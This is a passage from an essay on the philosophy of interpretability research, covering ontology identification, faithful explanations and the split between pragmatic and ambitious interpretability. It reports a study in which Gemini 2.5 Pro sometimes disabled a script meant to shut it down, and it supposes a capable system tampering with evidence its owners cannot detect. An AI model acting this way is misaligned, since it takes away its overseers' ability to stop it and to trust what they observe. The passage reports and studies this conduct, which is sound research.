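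They could stage a theft and see how the variable responds, just as the bank could test a high earner. But a very capable system might tamper with the evidence in ways its owners would not recognise, so they could not stage every kind of tampering or label the results. A wrong choice between two decompositions could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, which is why this aim comes closest to needing a unique ontology.

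Even so, the decompositions need to agree only about the diamond, and could disagree about walls, guards and lighting without affecting the goal. If the diamond's presence is a natural latent, any other variable that fully accounts for the same observations must determine it, although it may be hard to read off from that variable.

### Do artificial minds need ontologies at all?

Ontology identification often assumes that a system first translates what it observes into concepts, then reasons about those concepts to choose an action. In symbols, F(x) = R(O(x)), where F is the whole system, O is its ontology and R is its reasoner.

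Critics point out that this picture comes largely from how thinking feels to people, which may not match what happens even in human brains. A network may have no point at which it stops forming concepts and starts reasoning. Each layer transforms the output of the previous one, and the later layers may do the same kind of work as the earlier ones. Engineers have built systems with a separate model of the world, but this does not show that ordinary training produces one.

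The formula also fits too easily. One can cut a ten-layer network after any of its first nine layers and call everything before the cut O and everything after it R. That gives nine ontologies, so "ontology" no longer picks out anything special. Requiring R to look like symbolic reasoning, with explicit beliefs about explicit objects, would avoid this, but then perhaps no cut would qualify.

John Wentworth proved a theorem about a system that keeps a summary of its past observations and later has to choose the best action in any of a very wide range of games. The smallest summary that always allows this is equivalent to the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the states of the world. This does not refute the critics, because a network trained on a limited set of tasks can discard whatever those tasks do not require and so has no comparable reason to build a full model of the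 world.

A better reply is that an ontology does not require two stages. The variables a network uses can be spread over its layers, with one concept in the fifth and another in the twentieth. Even a light sensor that switches a wire on above a certain brightness has an ontology with one variable. Some researchers add that they are concerned with future systems that plan and pursue goals, which they think are more likely than current networks to have a recognisable model of the world, though others dispute this.

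This reply keeps the word "ontology" but limits what researchers can hope for. If a network's variables are numerous and keep changing from layer to layer, no single variable may correspond to "the diamond is in the vault". Researchers would then have to find several variables that together track the diamond, and check that every part of the network that affects the system's actions uses them.

### Explanations already in the network

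In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They hold that networks that generalise contain explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call the ideal form of these explanations "ur-explanations", and say that an explanation is faithful if the activations it predicts closely match the network's at every layer, not just at the output.

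Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts one Hilary Putnam and others used to defend scientific realism. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Networks also make accurate predictions about new cases, so their internal representations probably correspond to real things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and still holds under interventions, it probably approximates the ur-explanation.

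Their argument does not establish their conclusion that ur-explanations are unique. It gives a reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly true, but several descriptions can all be roughly true. Their test of faithfulness does not establish uniqueness either. They note that every network has a trivial explanation, a complete record of its computation, which matches the activations perfectly but does not help anyone understand the network. A good explanation must also be short and understandable, and they accept that the best one depends on the reader's existing concepts and purposes. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision.

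The two claims are compatible if the network's computation is the single target and people can describe it in different ways. Researchers could then be wrong about the network, which is most of what a realist wants, even if there were no single list of concepts to find.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. The principle would fail for a network that depends heavily on "alien concepts", which no translation makes understandable to humans. They do not argue that the principle is true, but they think interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form holds.

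Christopher Potts gives one reason for hope in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. But being able to inspect every part of a network does not guarantee a short explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the network's parameter count. For a model with 70 billion parameters, an explanation that grew with the square root of the count would have about 265,000 symbols, roughly a short book. One that grew with the 0.9th power would also meet this condition, but it would have almost six billion symbols.

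Explanatory optimism does not depend on a network having a unique ontology. A network could have a single ontology that no human could understand. If it has several, only one of them has to be understandable for explanatory optimism to be correct.

### Judging explanations by their results

Nanda's team moved in the other direction in late 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks in favour of whatever work seems most likely to help make advanced AI safe. The team recommends choosing a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks the real goal, and trying simple methods before complicated ones.

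The team's experience with sparse autoencoders influenced this decision. It had spent much of 2024 on them, often measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In hindsight, it could not say how useful a lower error was. It learned more by testing the prediction that detectors built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

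In another project, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. They did not need to examine its activations.

These choices do not commit the team to the view that explanations can be judged only by their usefulness. The post does not deny that there are facts about how a network works, and it says that complete reverse-engineering might succeed with enough time and investment. Its argument is about how to spend limited research time. Still, proxy tasks cannot distinguish between two decompositions that perform equally well on them, and the team accepts that a method can overfit to a task's quirks.

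Leo Gao of OpenAI answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing that reports of the ambitious programme's death were exaggerated. He pointed to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. He added in a comment that this was his personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. David Bau was asked about the change at a research workshop and replied with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which compares the field's situation to that of seventeenth-century Venetian glassmaking.

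As of 2026, the field has not settled on either approach. Barez and colleagues describe pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations and recommend neither for every purpose. They report that current tools for reading activations do not clearly help AI agents investigate other models, which favours trying simple methods first. Some researchers now pursue the ambitious goal by training models to have simpler circuits from the start.

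### Two slogans

Even if several explanations of a network can be correct, experiments can still rule others out. Most of the formulas for exclusive-or that Méloux and colleagues tried on one network failed the interchange test. Critics of pluralism sometimes say that it allows any explanation to count as correct, but this is nearly true only if researchers allow alignment maps of any complexity, which pluralists have good reason not to do.

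Interpretability needs one right explanation only when the explanations that pass the tests disagree about the question at hand, though a realist might say it always does. If every decomposition that passes the tests implies that a model recognises when it is being evaluated, researchers can rely on that conclusion without choosing among the decompositions. But if some imply that a variable tracks the diamond and others that it tracks the camera image, researchers should not use that variable to define a goal.
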